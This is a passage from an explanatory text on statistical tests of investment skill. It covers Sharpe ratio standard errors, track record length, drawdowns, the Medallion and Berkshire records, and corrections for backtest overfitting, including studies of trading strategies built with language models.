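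But a more accurate forecaster can be less profitable to follow because, as Taleb and Tetlock point out, binary forecasts differ from real exposures. If a put costs $1 and pays $10 in a crash, buying one after every warning returns about $3 on average. Clients of the less accurate forecaster would therefore make money, while clients of the careful one would miss the gain because they would never buy a put. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of a crash would serve clients better than either.

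Denrell thought Taleb had a coherent philosophy, but said it was possible that "we all have been seduced by a few hits of his". Universa describes its business as protection rather than prediction, yet Spitznagel also predicts crashes. In January 2023 he warned of "the greatest tinderbox-timebomb in financial history". In September 2026 he expected one more wild rally, followed, perhaps soon, by the largest crash of our lifetimes. He gave no date for the crash, so nobody can score that forecast the way Denrell and Fang scored the economists' forecasts.

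## How long a record must be to show skill

A decade of returns is weak evidence about a put hedge because the result depends on one or two events. Ordinary share returns provide more evidence, and when luck roughly follows a bell curve, a short formula gives the number of years needed to tell skill from luck.

### Years needed for an ordinary record

Suppose that over T years a fund's return above cash has an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the average is then s/√T, which gives a t-statistic of

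t = m / (s/√T) = (m/s) × √T = yearly Sharpe ratio × √T

To reach a t-statistic of 1.96, the usual two-sided 5% threshold, a fund needs (1.96 / ratio)² years of returns. A ratio of 0.5 takes about 15 years and a ratio of 0.3 about 43. Using monthly returns doesn't reduce the time needed, because they supply 12 times as many observations but the monthly ratio is smaller by a factor of √12, and the two effects cancel.

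Passing this test shows only that a fund beat cash. *Buffett's Alpha* (Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, 2018) puts the American stock market's Sharpe ratio at 0.49 between 1976 and 2017. At that ratio, an index fund would pass after 16 years. To test for skill, an investor has to divide alpha by the standard deviation of the yearly luck around the benchmark. The result is a form of information ratio, and the same formula gives the number of years needed. The invented fund from the start has an alpha of one point and a standard deviation of 3.2 points around its benchmark. Its ratio is therefore 0.31, which it would have to keep up for about 39 years to pass.

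Even these periods are too short for a reliable test. A manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 1.96 after about 15 years, but luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it, so the manager fails about half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call a power of 80%, a skilled manager needs a record of (2.80 / ratio)² years.

| True ratio | Years for a 50% chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance | Chance of passing after ten years |
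|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 126 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 43 | 87 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 | 35% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 89% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 | Almost 100% |

Most real funds belong near the top of this table. Among 2,872 American share funds with at least ten years of returns, Frazzini and colleagues found that only 5% had an information ratio above 0.39, and some of those were lucky. A fund whose true ratio was 0.39 would need a 25-year record to have an even chance of passing.

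So a failed test is weak evidence that a manager lacks skill. After ten years, 84% of managers with a true ratio of 0.3 will have failed. The other 16% will look better than they are, because passing requires an estimated ratio of at least 0.62, about twice their true ratio.

### The margin of error in a Sharpe ratio

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how precisely a record measures the ratio itself. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve,

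standard error of SR = √((1 + SR²/2) / n)

Here n is the number of returns and SR is the ratio per period, so monthly returns need a monthly ratio. The 1 comes from the error in the average return and the SR²/2 from the error in the standard deviation.

A fund with a yearly ratio of 1 over three years has a monthly ratio of 0.29, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.17 a month, or 0.59 a year. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, puts the yearly ratio directly into the formula as a cautious approximation and gets 0.71. With either standard error, a fund that looks twice as good as the stock market could easily be worse than the market.

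Short records produce most of the extreme Sharpe ratios because they are so imprecise. In Frazzini and colleagues' data, a fund needed a ratio above 1.10 to rank in the top 1% of all American stock funds. The threshold was 0.74 among funds with at least ten years of history and 0.63 among those with at least 40 years.

### Adjusting for lopsided returns

Later researchers extended Lo's formula to returns that don't follow a bell curve:

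standard error of SR = √(V / (n − 1)), where V = 1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²

γ₃ is the skewness of the returns and γ₄ is their kurtosis. For a bell curve, γ₃ is 0 and γ₄ is 3, which brings back Lo's 1 + SR²/2. Negative skew makes V larger because the errors in the average and the standard deviation then reinforce each other. A record that happens to contain few large losses has too high an average and too low a standard deviation, and both raise the ratio.

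Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, used this standard error to define the probabilistic Sharpe ratio:

PSR = Φ((SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) / √V)

SR* is a threshold the investor chooses, such as zero or the benchmark's Sharpe ratio. Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability under the bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.645) is 95%.

A PSR of 95% means that a manager whose true ratio is only SR* would show a lower ratio than this one 95% of the time. Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, call a figure of this kind the "skill percentage", but it is not the chance that the manager is skilled, which also depends on how common skill is. Suppose 10% of managers have a true ratio of 0.5 and the rest have zero. After ten years, 47% of the skilled managers and 5% of the others will have a PSR above 95%, so only about half of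 the managers with such a PSR are skilled. If 1% of managers are skilled, the share falls to 9%.

Turning the formula around gives the minimum track record length, the number of returns at which the PSR reaches a chosen level:

minimum length = 1 + V × (z / (SR − SR*))²

At the 95% level, z is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because the test now counts errors in one direction only. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) uses the version with SR* = 0 as one of five checks on computer-selected trading strategies.

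The next table applies the formula to three funds with the same yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.79. Two are the invented funds that Θ, the manipulation-proof score, ranked differently. One has rare losses and the other has rare gains.

| Fund | Skewness | Kurtosis | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped returns | 0 | 3 | 54 months |
| +2% in most months, −18% in one month out of 20 | −4.1 | 18 | 113 months |
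| 0% in most months, +20% in one month out of 20 | +4.1 | 18 | 16 months |

Negative skew doubles the length of record needed to show skill. The 16 months in the last row is too short, because the formula is an approximation for long records and doesn't hold over so few months. The fund with rare gains has a 44% chance of having no gains in that time, and its record would then show no evidence of skill.

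A stricter threshold affects the minimum length of the record more than the skew does. If the investor wants evidence that the first fund is better than the stock market, whose ratio is 0.49, the minimum rises from 54 months to 30 years.

### When smoothing inflates the ratio

Both standard errors above assume that one month's return is unrelated to the next. That assumption is roughly true for a fund that holds large listed shares. But hedge funds often own assets that seldom trade and value them partly from old prices, so part of a loss in March may not appear in their reported returns until April.

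Suppose a fund reports the average of this month's true return and last month's. A gain of 6% after a loss of 4% then appears as a gain of 1%. The long-run average return is unchanged, but the monthly standard deviation falls by 29%, which raises the monthly Sharpe ratio by 41%. The fund's yearly results hardly change, because nearly all the delayed gains and losses arrive within the same year.

Investors see the inflated figure because analysts usually multiply the monthly ratio by √12 to get a yearly one. Lo showed that this is correct only in special cases. In his sample, the method overstated one hedge fund's yearly ratio by 65%, and correcting the error greatly changed the funds' ranking.

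Benhamou and colleagues give the correction for returns that fade by a constant proportion ρ, so that the correlation between months is ρ at a distance of one month, ρ² at two and so on:

yearly ratio = √12 × monthly ratio / δ

δ² = 1 + (2ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (1 − (1 − ρ¹²) / (12 × (1 − ρ)))

| Correlation between one month and the next | δ | Yearly ratio when the √12 rule gives 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
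| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.61 |

One of their propositions reverses the direction of the error. When ρ is positive, δ is above 1 and the √12 rule makes the fund look better than it is.

Smoothing also means an investor needs a longer record. At a ρ of 0.3, a fund with a reported ratio of 1.00 needs about seven years to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. It would need just under four if its returns were independent.

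### How long a skilled manager can be losing

Over T years, a manager with a yearly ratio of R expects to gain R × T yearly standard deviations, while luck typically moves the result by about √T. The two are equal when T is 1/R², which is four years for a ratio of 0.5 and 11 years for 0.3. Before then, the typical effect of luck is larger than the expected effect of skill.

Landolfi simulated thousands of records with bell-shaped returns and a known true ratio, and measured how long and how deep their losing spells were. The table gives his results for five-year records of a strategy with a yearly standard deviation of ten points.

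| True Sharpe ratio | Longest spell below an earlier peak: typical | One record in ten is worse than | Largest fall from a peak: typical | One record in ten is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 18 points | 30 points |
| 1.0 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 14 points | 22 points |
| 1.5 | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 11 points | 17 points |
| 2.0 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 10 points | 14 points |

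A manager with a ratio of 0.5 will usually spend almost two of the five years below an earlier peak, so an investor who dismisses anyone with such a spell will dismiss most managers of this quality. Landolfi suggests treating the one-in-ten level as a warning. Beyond it, the investor must either accept that the manager was unlucky or lower the estimate of the manager's ratio.

Longer records contain longer spells. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud found that, in a ten-year record with a ratio of R, the spell in progress at the end has a 5% chance of having lasted more than about 2.14/R² years. That is about two years for a ratio of 1 and more than eight and a half years for a ratio of 0.5. Landolfi's later calculations agree with this rule.

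Bailey and López de Prado have a related rule that they call "triple penance", which says that recovering from a loss takes three times as long as making it. The rule follows from tracing the result of a manager who is always at the unlucky 5% level. After t years, that manager's total is

R × t − 1.645 × √t

in standard deviations. The total falls until t = (1.645 / 2R)² and returns to zero at four times that date. With a ratio of 0.5, the decline lasts 2.7 years and the recovery another 8.1.

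Serial correlation changes these numbers. According to Opalesque, a hedge fund news service, Bailey and López de Prado found that ignoring it can understate a hedge fund's potential losses by as much as 70%. The rule of three may also fail, because funds with positive serial correlation are more volatile than they look and can recover faster.

Even the best long record contains a very bad period. Between June 1998 and February 2000, Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway lost 44% of its market value while the American stock market gained 32%. An ordinary fund manager with those results would probably have been fired.

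### Where the formulas break

Most estimates of the tail exponent for share indices are below 4. An exponent that low makes the true kurtosis infinite, so the extended standard error has no correct value. The kurtosis estimated from a record, γ₄, depends mainly on whether the record includes a crash. The plain t-test of whether the ratio is zero is more reliable because it needs only a long record and a finite variance, and the variance is finite with an exponent of 3.

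No formula can allow for a loss that the record doesn't contain. The nineteen-in-twenty strategy has a true alpha of zero, so it should pass the t-test with a positive result only 2.5% of the time. But after ten years it passes if it has had no bad year, which happens 60% of the time. After 100 years of yearly results it still passes if it has had two bad years or fewer, which happens 12% of the time, although the average is five.

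Correcting for skewness and kurtosis doesn't solve this, since both are estimated from the same record. The earlier fund earns 1% a month except for a 1-in-100 chance of losing 99%. If it also has ordinary variation with a standard deviation of one percentage point, its monthly Sharpe ratio is about 1 until the loss comes. Its returns until then look like a bell curve, so the minimum track record length is just over five months. The fund has a 94% chance of avoiding the loss for six months. Lo's imaginary put seller, Capital Decimation Partners, had slightly positive skewness after eight years. Even if its kurtosis had been 10, its annual Sharpe ratio of 1.94 would have passed the test after 15 months.

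The formulas also assume that the manager's skill stays the same throughout the test. The test takes 43 years for a ratio of 0.3, which is longer than most careers, and only 37% of American funds last even 20 years. Over that time, markets change and competitors copy what works. Suppose a manager has a ratio of 1 for ten years and then loses all skill. If results match expectations in both decades, the ratio over the full 20 years is 0.5 and the t-statistic is 2.24, so the manager still passes the test ten years after losing the skill.

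### Medallion

A few records are so strong that they are easily long enough to show skill. One is that of the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, a computer-driven trading firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. A 2019 book on Simons by Gregory Zuckerman, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, gives the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66% a year before fees and 39% after.

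Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, list the fund's profit and size for each of the 31 years. The yearly returns in their list have a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. If cash earned about 3% a year, the Sharpe ratio over the full record is about 2 and the t-statistic about 11. With cash at about 6% in the early period, the first six years are enough to pass the higher threshold that such short records require, but the first five are not.

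The pattern of returns also makes a hidden crash risk less likely. The fund's worst year was 1989, when it made no profit, and its three best were 2000, 2007 and 2008, when it gained 128%, 137% and 152%. A fund that made its money by selling insurance against falling markets would have done badly in 2008. Yearly figures could still hide large losses within a year.

In a 2020 paper, finance professor Bradford Cornell called the Medallion Fund's record the "ultimate counterexample" to the theory that markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect what investors know. He found no adequate explanation for the record, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*.

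Zuckerman finds it less puzzling. In a comment quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, he points to "ample and cheap leverage", which lenders offered because the returns were so consistent. He attributes that consistency to talent, better data, the way the firm is run and its willingness to limit the fund's size. Leverage can explain how a small advantage on each trade became 66% a year, but not a Sharpe ratio of 2, because borrowing doesn't change that ratio.

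The skill also seems to have been specific to one strategy. Cornell later looked at two Renaissance funds for outside investors and found their returns "relatively mundane", according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*. Someone who bought those funds because of Medallion's record was relying on evidence about a different portfolio.

Guo and Liu dispute a different claim, that Medallion compounded at 63% a year. At that rate, its first $20 million would have grown to $78 trillion by the end of 2018, more than the whole American stock market was worth. But the fund paid out most of its profits and for years stayed at or below about $10 billion. Its trading profits over the 31 years totaled a little over $100 billion, from which they estimate a compound return of 31.8% a year before fees.

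Their estimate understates what the fund earned on its capital. In their own example, a fund starts each of two years with 100 and makes 50 each time. They count a final 200, or 41% a year, which assumes that the first 50 earned nothing after it was paid out at the end of the first year. The money-weighted return is exactly 50%. High yearly returns are still good evidence of skill when the fund pays them out, but investors couldn't have compounded their money at 63% a year for three decades, because the strategy worked only up to a certain size.

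### Berkshire Hathaway

Berkshire's ratio is much lower than Medallion's, but its record is longer. Frazzini and colleagues studied its returns for the period from October 1976 to March 2017. The shares averaged 18.6% a year above cash with a standard deviation of 23.5 points, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.79. That was the highest of any American share with at least 40 years of data. The information ratio, which adjusts for market risk, was 0.64. Multiplying this by the square root of 40.5 years gives a t-statistic of 4.1, close to the 4.01 from the study's full regression.

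The study attributes Buffett's lead to leverage and the kind of company he bought. It estimates that Berkshire's leverage averaged 1.7. Much of this leverage came from its insurance businesses, which collect premiums long before they pay claims. These funds cost Berkshire about 1.7% a year, roughly three points less than the American government paid on short-term bills, and no lender could demand them back in a crisis as LTCM's lenders did. Leverage explains only part of the result, because the stock market with the same leverage would have returned about 12.7% a year above cash, six points less than Berkshire.

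Frazzini and colleagues added factors to the benchmark to analyse the choice of companies. A factor is the return on a mechanical rule, such as buying cheap shares and selling expensive ones short. The table shows the alpha that remains as factors are added, with t-statistics in brackets.

| Benchmark includes | Berkshire shares | The listed shares it owned |
|---|---|---|
| The market | 13.4% (4.01) | 5.8% (3.09) |
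| + company size, cheapness and recent price rises | 11.0% (3.30) | 4.5% (2.46) |
| + a preference for low-beta shares | 8.5% (2.55) | 3.0% (1.62) |
| + a preference for profitable, growing, stable companies | 5.4% (1.55) | 0.3% (0.16) |

In "Buffett's Alpha", Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Heje Pedersen conclude that Buffett's returns were "neither luck nor magic" but a reward for buying cheap, safe, high-quality shares with borrowed money. All three work for AQR, which manages money using similar methods and has also criticized hedging with put options.

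Their regressions show that Buffett followed a consistent style, which someone picking shares by coin toss would not have done, but they can't show that the style was bound to make money. Researchers described the last two factors decades after he began, when they could see which rules had worked. No cheap fund followed those factors in 1976, so by Cochrane and Moskowitz's standard the return from them still counted as alpha then. Frazzini and colleagues accept that finding the style early and sticking to it through bad years was an achievement.

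Berkshire's remaining alpha in the last row may still have been above zero. The estimate is 5.4% with a t-statistic of 1.55, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −1% to 12%. If the average alpha and the volatility of the unexplained returns stayed the same, the record would have to last about 65 years for the t-statistic to reach 1.96. The four-decade record shows that Berkshire beat the market, but it is too short to show whether Buffett added anything beyond the style.

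Berkshire's record also differs sharply before and after 1996. By the study's five-year figures, it led the market by about 21 points a year until 1995 and by about two points from 1996 on. At Berkshire's average beta of 0.69, a two-point lead corresponds to an alpha of about four points, and if its returns varied as much as before, the t-statistic for the later period is only about 1. Frazzini and colleagues suggest that Berkshire may have grown too large for its early methods, since it first bought small companies and later had to buy big ones. An investor who relied on the 40-year average in 2017 would have expected much more than Berkshire had delivered over the previous two decades.

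## Correcting for the number of strategies tried

The tests in the previous section assume that nobody picked the record for its result. That is rarely true of a backtest, which simulates how a trading rule would have performed on past prices. A computer can run thousands of backtests in a day, and investors usually see only the best one. A rule chosen this way may fit chance patterns in past prices that won't recur, a problem called backtest overfitting.

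In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that read company news can predict share prices. In an exploratory analysis, they tried 75 combinations of a model and a market condition, and kept the eight that had worked in two separate quarters of 2025. Trading strategies built on these eight had yearly Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 in the second of those quarters. In the first seven months of 2026, five of the eight combinations pointed the wrong way, and all the strategies lost money after costs.

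### The best of many unskilled strategies

Suppose N independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over T years, luck spreads their yearly ratios around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. The highest of them has an expected value of about

expected highest ratio = √V × K(N)

K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

V is the variance of the ratios across the N trials, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations under the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

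With 100 strategies, K is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or 2.53. Over five years √V is 0.447, so the best of the 100 should have a yearly ratio of about 1.1 even if none of them reflects skill. That is more than twice the American stock market's long-run ratio of 0.49.

A longer test lowers this figure. Santoni and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for the number of years that keeps the expected highest ratio below a chosen target:

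years needed ≈ 2 × ln N / target²

For 100 trials and a target of 1, the rule gives about nine years. This is conservative, since the fuller formula gives 2.53², or 6.4 years.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

In 2014 Bailey and López de Prado used this formula to build a test, the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR). It is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with the threshold raised from zero to the highest ratio expected from luck alone among the strategies tried.

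*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) applies this correction to 100 strategies that the language model GPT-4.1 wrote for 453 American stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. The software logged every backtest. The best strategy was a contrarian rule based on recent price moves and trading volume, with a ratio of 1.69 after costs.

1. The log contained 102 trials, for which K is 2.54.
2. The trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, so the threshold was 0.48 × 2.54, or about 1.21.
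3. The strategy beat the threshold by 0.48. Dividing by the standard error of a five-year ratio, 0.447, gives 1.07.
4. Under the bell curve, Φ(1.07) is 86%, which is below the usual requirement of 95%.

The full formula also adjusts the standard error for skewness and kurtosis, which makes little difference here. If this had been the only strategy tried, the same record would have scored over 99.9%. From 2022 to 2025, on data the search had not used, the strategy's ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.67 for an S&P 500 index fund.

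The DSR corrects only for selection. Gençay also deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns, and its Sharpe ratio of about 35 gave it a DSR of 100%.

### Bonferroni, haircuts and resampling

The Bonferroni correction, which is older and simpler, divides the permitted error rate by the number of strategies tried. To keep the chance of any false positive among 100 strategies below 5%, each must pass a test at the 0.05% level, which takes 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.645. The table compares the two corrections over five years, for independent strategies with bell-shaped daily returns.

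| Strategies tried | Expected highest ratio without skill | Ratio needed under Bonferroni | Ratio needed for a DSR of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.47 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.74 | 2.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 1.98 | 2.46 |

Requiring a DSR of 95% is stricter than the Bonferroni correction, which people often call harsh. It adds 1.645 standard errors of a single ratio to the expected highest one, although the highest of 100 ratios varies less than half as much as a single ratio. As a result, only about one unskilled search in 700 would pass, rather than the one in 20 that a 95% threshold might suggest.

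The finance researchers Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu express the correction as a "haircut", the percentage by which an investor should reduce the reported ratio. They start with the p-value, the chance that a strategy without skill would produce a ratio at least this far from zero. In the Bonferroni version, they multiply the p-value by the number of trials, then find the ratio that would have this larger p-value in a single test. For the best of 100 strategies over five years, a ratio of 2 shrinks to 1.5, a haircut of 25%. A ratio of 1.5 shrinks to 0.78, a haircut of 48%, and a ratio of 1 shrinks to zero. The common practice of halving every backtested ratio therefore cuts strong results too much and weak ones too little.

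The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when strategies resemble each other. Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) accounts for the resemblance by drawing dates at random from the history and keeping all the strategies' returns for each date together. It then measures how often luck alone produces a winner as good as the actual one. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes two later refinements, one that detects real winners more often and one that identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark, not just the best.

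These methods suit a search that has ended. For a search that keeps adding strategies, *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) proposes tests that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. The tests are like bets against the claim that a strategy has no edge. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, a stake of $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often the researcher checks the results.

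### Estimating the winner's true ratio

A pass or a fail doesn't tell an investor how good the winning strategy is likely to be. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared several ways of estimating the true ratio of a strategy chosen because it ranked first. His recommended method, James–Stein shrinkage, pulls the winner towards the average of all the trials:

estimate = average + s × (highest − average)

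s = 1 − (N − 2) × (variance due to luck) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If s comes out negative, it counts as zero.

Suppose the ratios of 100 strategies over five years average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the best is 1.5. Luck alone would produce a variance of 0.2, but the actual variance is 0.36, so the strategies probably differ in quality. The formula gives an s of 0.45 and an estimate of about 0.68 for the best strategy. If the standard deviation had been 0.45, as luck alone would produce, the estimate would have been close to zero.

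Another approach is to subtract the expected highest ratio, 1.13, from 1.5, which gives 0.37. That is too low in this example because it treats the winner's whole advantage over the others as luck.

Pav ran 60,000 simulations with between 10 and 2,500 independent strategies and records of six months to eight years. James–Stein estimates had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the winners' true ratios, compared with 0.62 for the subtraction method and 0.21 for the unadjusted ratios. An investor comparing the best strategies of two research teams would therefore learn little from the unadjusted ratios.

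When the correlations between the strategies' returns were above 0.75, the order changed. The unadjusted ratio did best, at 0.46, and James–Stein fell to 0.32. Luck then moves all the ratios up or down together, so it has less influence on which strategy ranks first.

### How many trials were there?

All of these corrections depend on what else people tried, which is rarely known. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, examined 75 papers that tested trading strategies based on language models. Seven adjusted their results for the number of trials. Another 23 reported a number without adjusting for it, but in 13 of those the number counted repeated runs of one strategy. That leaves only 17 papers that either disclosed the size of their search or corrected for it.

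Thirteen papers stated a Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2. The median test across all the papers lasted 12 months. In a test that short, the best of 25 unskilled strategies should have a ratio of 2.

Even an honest count of the strategies tried can be too low. A manager who tests one rule from a published article has run one trial, but the article's author may have run hundreds on the same data, and other people may have tried similar rules and published nothing. *QuantCortex* (2026) handles an incomplete history by stating that its results hold only for the strategies in the study. An investor can also calculate how many trials it would take for luck alone to explain the record. Over five years, a ratio of 1 matches the expected best of 45 unskilled strategies, and few people could credibly claim to have tried fewer variations than that. A ratio of 1.5 matches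 the expected best of about 1,400 strategies, and a ratio of 2 the best of about 150,000.

The opposite problem is that many trials are nearly the same. A rule that compares prices with their 50-day average and another that uses 51 days hardly count as two attempts. Researchers therefore estimate an effective number of trials, often with a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation)

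An average correlation of 0.04 reduces 100 trials to the equivalent of 20 independent ones. Another method splits the returns into unrelated components and counts how many account for most of the variation. This requires a reliable table of correlations, which is hard to get when there are more strategies than days of data. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) uses a statistical adjustment for that case. In simulations with independent strategies, the adjustment recovered their true number almost exactly. Santoni and colleagues compare the strategies' settings instead of their returns.

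The methods can disagree widely. In a follow-up study, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) ran more searches with language models. For about 100 trials, the Kish formula gave between 10 and 32 effective trials, while the component method gave only six to eight. In the searches with GPT-4.1, more than 60% of the candidates had returns almost identical to those of an earlier candidate.

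The next table shows how this choice would change the conclusion about the contrarian strategy with a ratio of 1.69, assuming the spread of the trials' ratios stays as measured.

| Number of trials used | Threshold | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 102 (all of them) | 1.21 | 86% |
| 32 | 1.00 | 94% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 98% |
| 7 | 0.66 | 99% |

The strategy fails with 32 trials and passes with 20, and both counts are defensible. Its poor later result only weakly supports the count of 32, because four years of data leave a 95% interval from −0.80 to 1.14 for the true ratio.

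Using an effective number of strategies can also correct for correlation twice. If strategies are correlated because they all hold the same market, their ratios rise and fall together. This reduces the measured spread V, which already lowers the threshold, so the full count is the right one to use. The effective number is needed for near-copies, which raise the count without adding new chances to win. Near-copies of mediocre strategies also narrow the spread, so a search with access to its own threshold could lower it by adding them.

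### Three searches with known counts

Dehkordi and colleagues logged every filter, model and strategy variant they evaluated, and had logged 545 trials when they tested their main strategies over 139 trading days in 2026. K is 3.08 for 545 trials, and the standard error of a daily ratio over that period is 0.085, so the threshold was a daily ratio of 0.26. This is equivalent to an annual ratio of 4.2, about twice that of the Medallion fund. A DSR of 95% would have required an annual ratio of about 6.4.

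The best strategy after costs held one share on each side on a handful of days. Its yearly ratio was 1.5 and its DSR was 2.4%. No realistic strategy could have passed in 139 days, so failing this test is almost no evidence against a strategy. The study's better evidence is that none of the strategies reached the top 5% of portfolios built on random signals before costs, and all the main ones except the best lost money after costs. Later exploratory work brought the log to 1,620 trials, but that raises the threshold only to 0.29, so the exact count matters far less than the shortness of the test.

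Graziano (2026), in *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, studied a strategy that bets that the gap between PepsiCo's and Coca-Cola's share prices will return to normal. He tried 901 combinations of how wide the gap must be to enter a trade and how narrow to exit it. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 0.67 between 2018 and 2023, from nine trades. Excluding the market turmoil of early 2020, its Sharpe ratio was 0.28 and its DSR was 42%.

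That DSR implies a threshold of only about 0.37, because the rules were so alike that their Sharpe ratios hardly differed. Even so, the best rule didn't beat it. If the 901 rules had been independent, the threshold would have been about 1.5 and the DSR below 1%. From 2023 the strategy made a single trade, which lost $28,131 of an initial $100,000. One trade is little evidence about luck, but the old relationship between the two share prices also seems to have broken down, and correcting for the number of trials can't predict that.

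Gençay's follow-up built the threshold into the search. The program could report a strategy only if it beat a threshold based on the trials so far. In 36 of 37 such searches, it reported nothing, while all 16 ordinary searches reported a strategy. None of the strategies from either kind of search had a ratio clearly above zero on later data. But the margin of error was typically 0.9 either way, so the tests could have missed a moderate amount of skill.

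### When a correction rejects real skill

The searches contained no strategy with a known advantage, so they can't show how often such a threshold rejects good ones. The table estimates the two errors under different rules for 100 hypothetical strategies with five years of data each.

| Rule | Chance that at least one of 100 unskilled strategies passes | Chance that a strategy with a true ratio of 1 passes |
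|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test, no correction | 99% | 72% |
| Bonferroni | 5% | 15% |
| DSR of at least 95% | 0.15% | 3% |

A true ratio of 1 is excellent, yet the DSR would reject such a strategy 97 times out of 100.

The DSR can also penalise a search that includes good strategies, because real differences in quality widen the spread of ratios and raise the threshold. In the earlier example of 100 strategies, such differences account for part of the standard deviation of 0.6. The threshold is 0.6 × 2.53, or 1.52, and the winner's ratio of 1.5 gives a DSR of 48%. But if the true ratios follow a bell curve around zero, the winner has about a 99% chance of a true ratio above zero. Santoni and colleagues reduce the problem by calculating V from sampling error alone. In this example, that would lower the threshold to 1.13 and raise the DSR to 79%.

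In simulated markets, the same researchers found that the DSR ranked a strategy with a real advantage above one without in 98.8% of comparisons. On real data, they found no relation between later results and a score that combines the DSR with four other checks, though few strategies in that sample seem to have had any advantage.

Some strategies pass careful statistical tests. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) corrected for error in return forecasts made by machine learning, rather than for the number of strategies tried. The best of the portfolios that bought shares with high forecasts and sold short those with low ones were still significantly better than the market.

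How strict the test should be depends on how much each kind of mistake would cost. If a strategy without skill loses one point a year in fees and trading costs, and a skilled one earns three, investing is profitable on average whenever the chance of skill exceeds 25%. Requiring a DSR of 95% would then rule out many good investments. A shrunken estimate of the Sharpe ratio, combined with a view of how common skill is, would be a better guide to whether to invest and how much. If the strategy uses heavy borrowing or sells insurance against crashes, a high hurdle makes sense because a false positive could cost the investor everything.

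New data can reduce both errors. Once the manager has fixed the rule, its later results count as a single trial. Over the next five years, the rule would need a ratio of 0.74 to pass, instead of 1.87, and the investor can keep the stake small in the meantime.

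## Testing whole populations of funds for skill

After correcting for multiple testing, a single winner needs a stronger record to count as evidence of skill. Researchers can also examine the whole population of mutual funds, because databases list thousands of them, including most of those that closed. Even if no manager had any skill, some funds could end up with outstanding records by luck. If more funds have such records than luck alone would produce, that is evidence that some managers are skilled, even if nobody can tell which ones.

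Cochrane explains the idea in notes on this research. The more a fund's returns vary from year to year, the further luck can push its average. If luck has a standard deviation of six points a year, the ten-year averages of funds without skill should have a standard deviation of 6/√10, or 1.9 points. If the actual averages have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, luck can't explain all of the spread, so the true alphas must also differ, with a standard deviation of √(2.3² − 1.9²), or about 1.3 points.

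Real funds have records of different lengths, take different amounts of risk and often make the same bets, so researchers rely on simulation instead of this formula.

### How the fund bootstrap works

The usual method is the bootstrap, which uses a fund's own past returns to show what luck could have done. It has five steps.

1. Estimate the fund's alpha from its actual returns.
2. Subtract that alpha from every return, so that the adjusted record has an alpha of exactly zero.
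3. Draw months at random from the adjusted record, putting each one back after drawing it, to make a new record.
4. Estimate the alpha of the new record. Whatever it is, it comes from luck.
5. Do the same for every fund, rank the results from worst to best, and repeat the whole procedure thousands of times.

For example, the invented fund's returns over five years, relative to its benchmark, were 6, 0, −1, −2 and 2 points, an average of one. Subtracting that average from each year's figure leaves 5, −1, −2, −3 and 1. Five random draws from these figures, with repeats allowed, might give 5, 1, −1, 5 and −2. They average 1.6 points, so this simulated fund has a better record than the original despite having no skill. Of the 3,125 possible sets of draws, 24% average at least one point.

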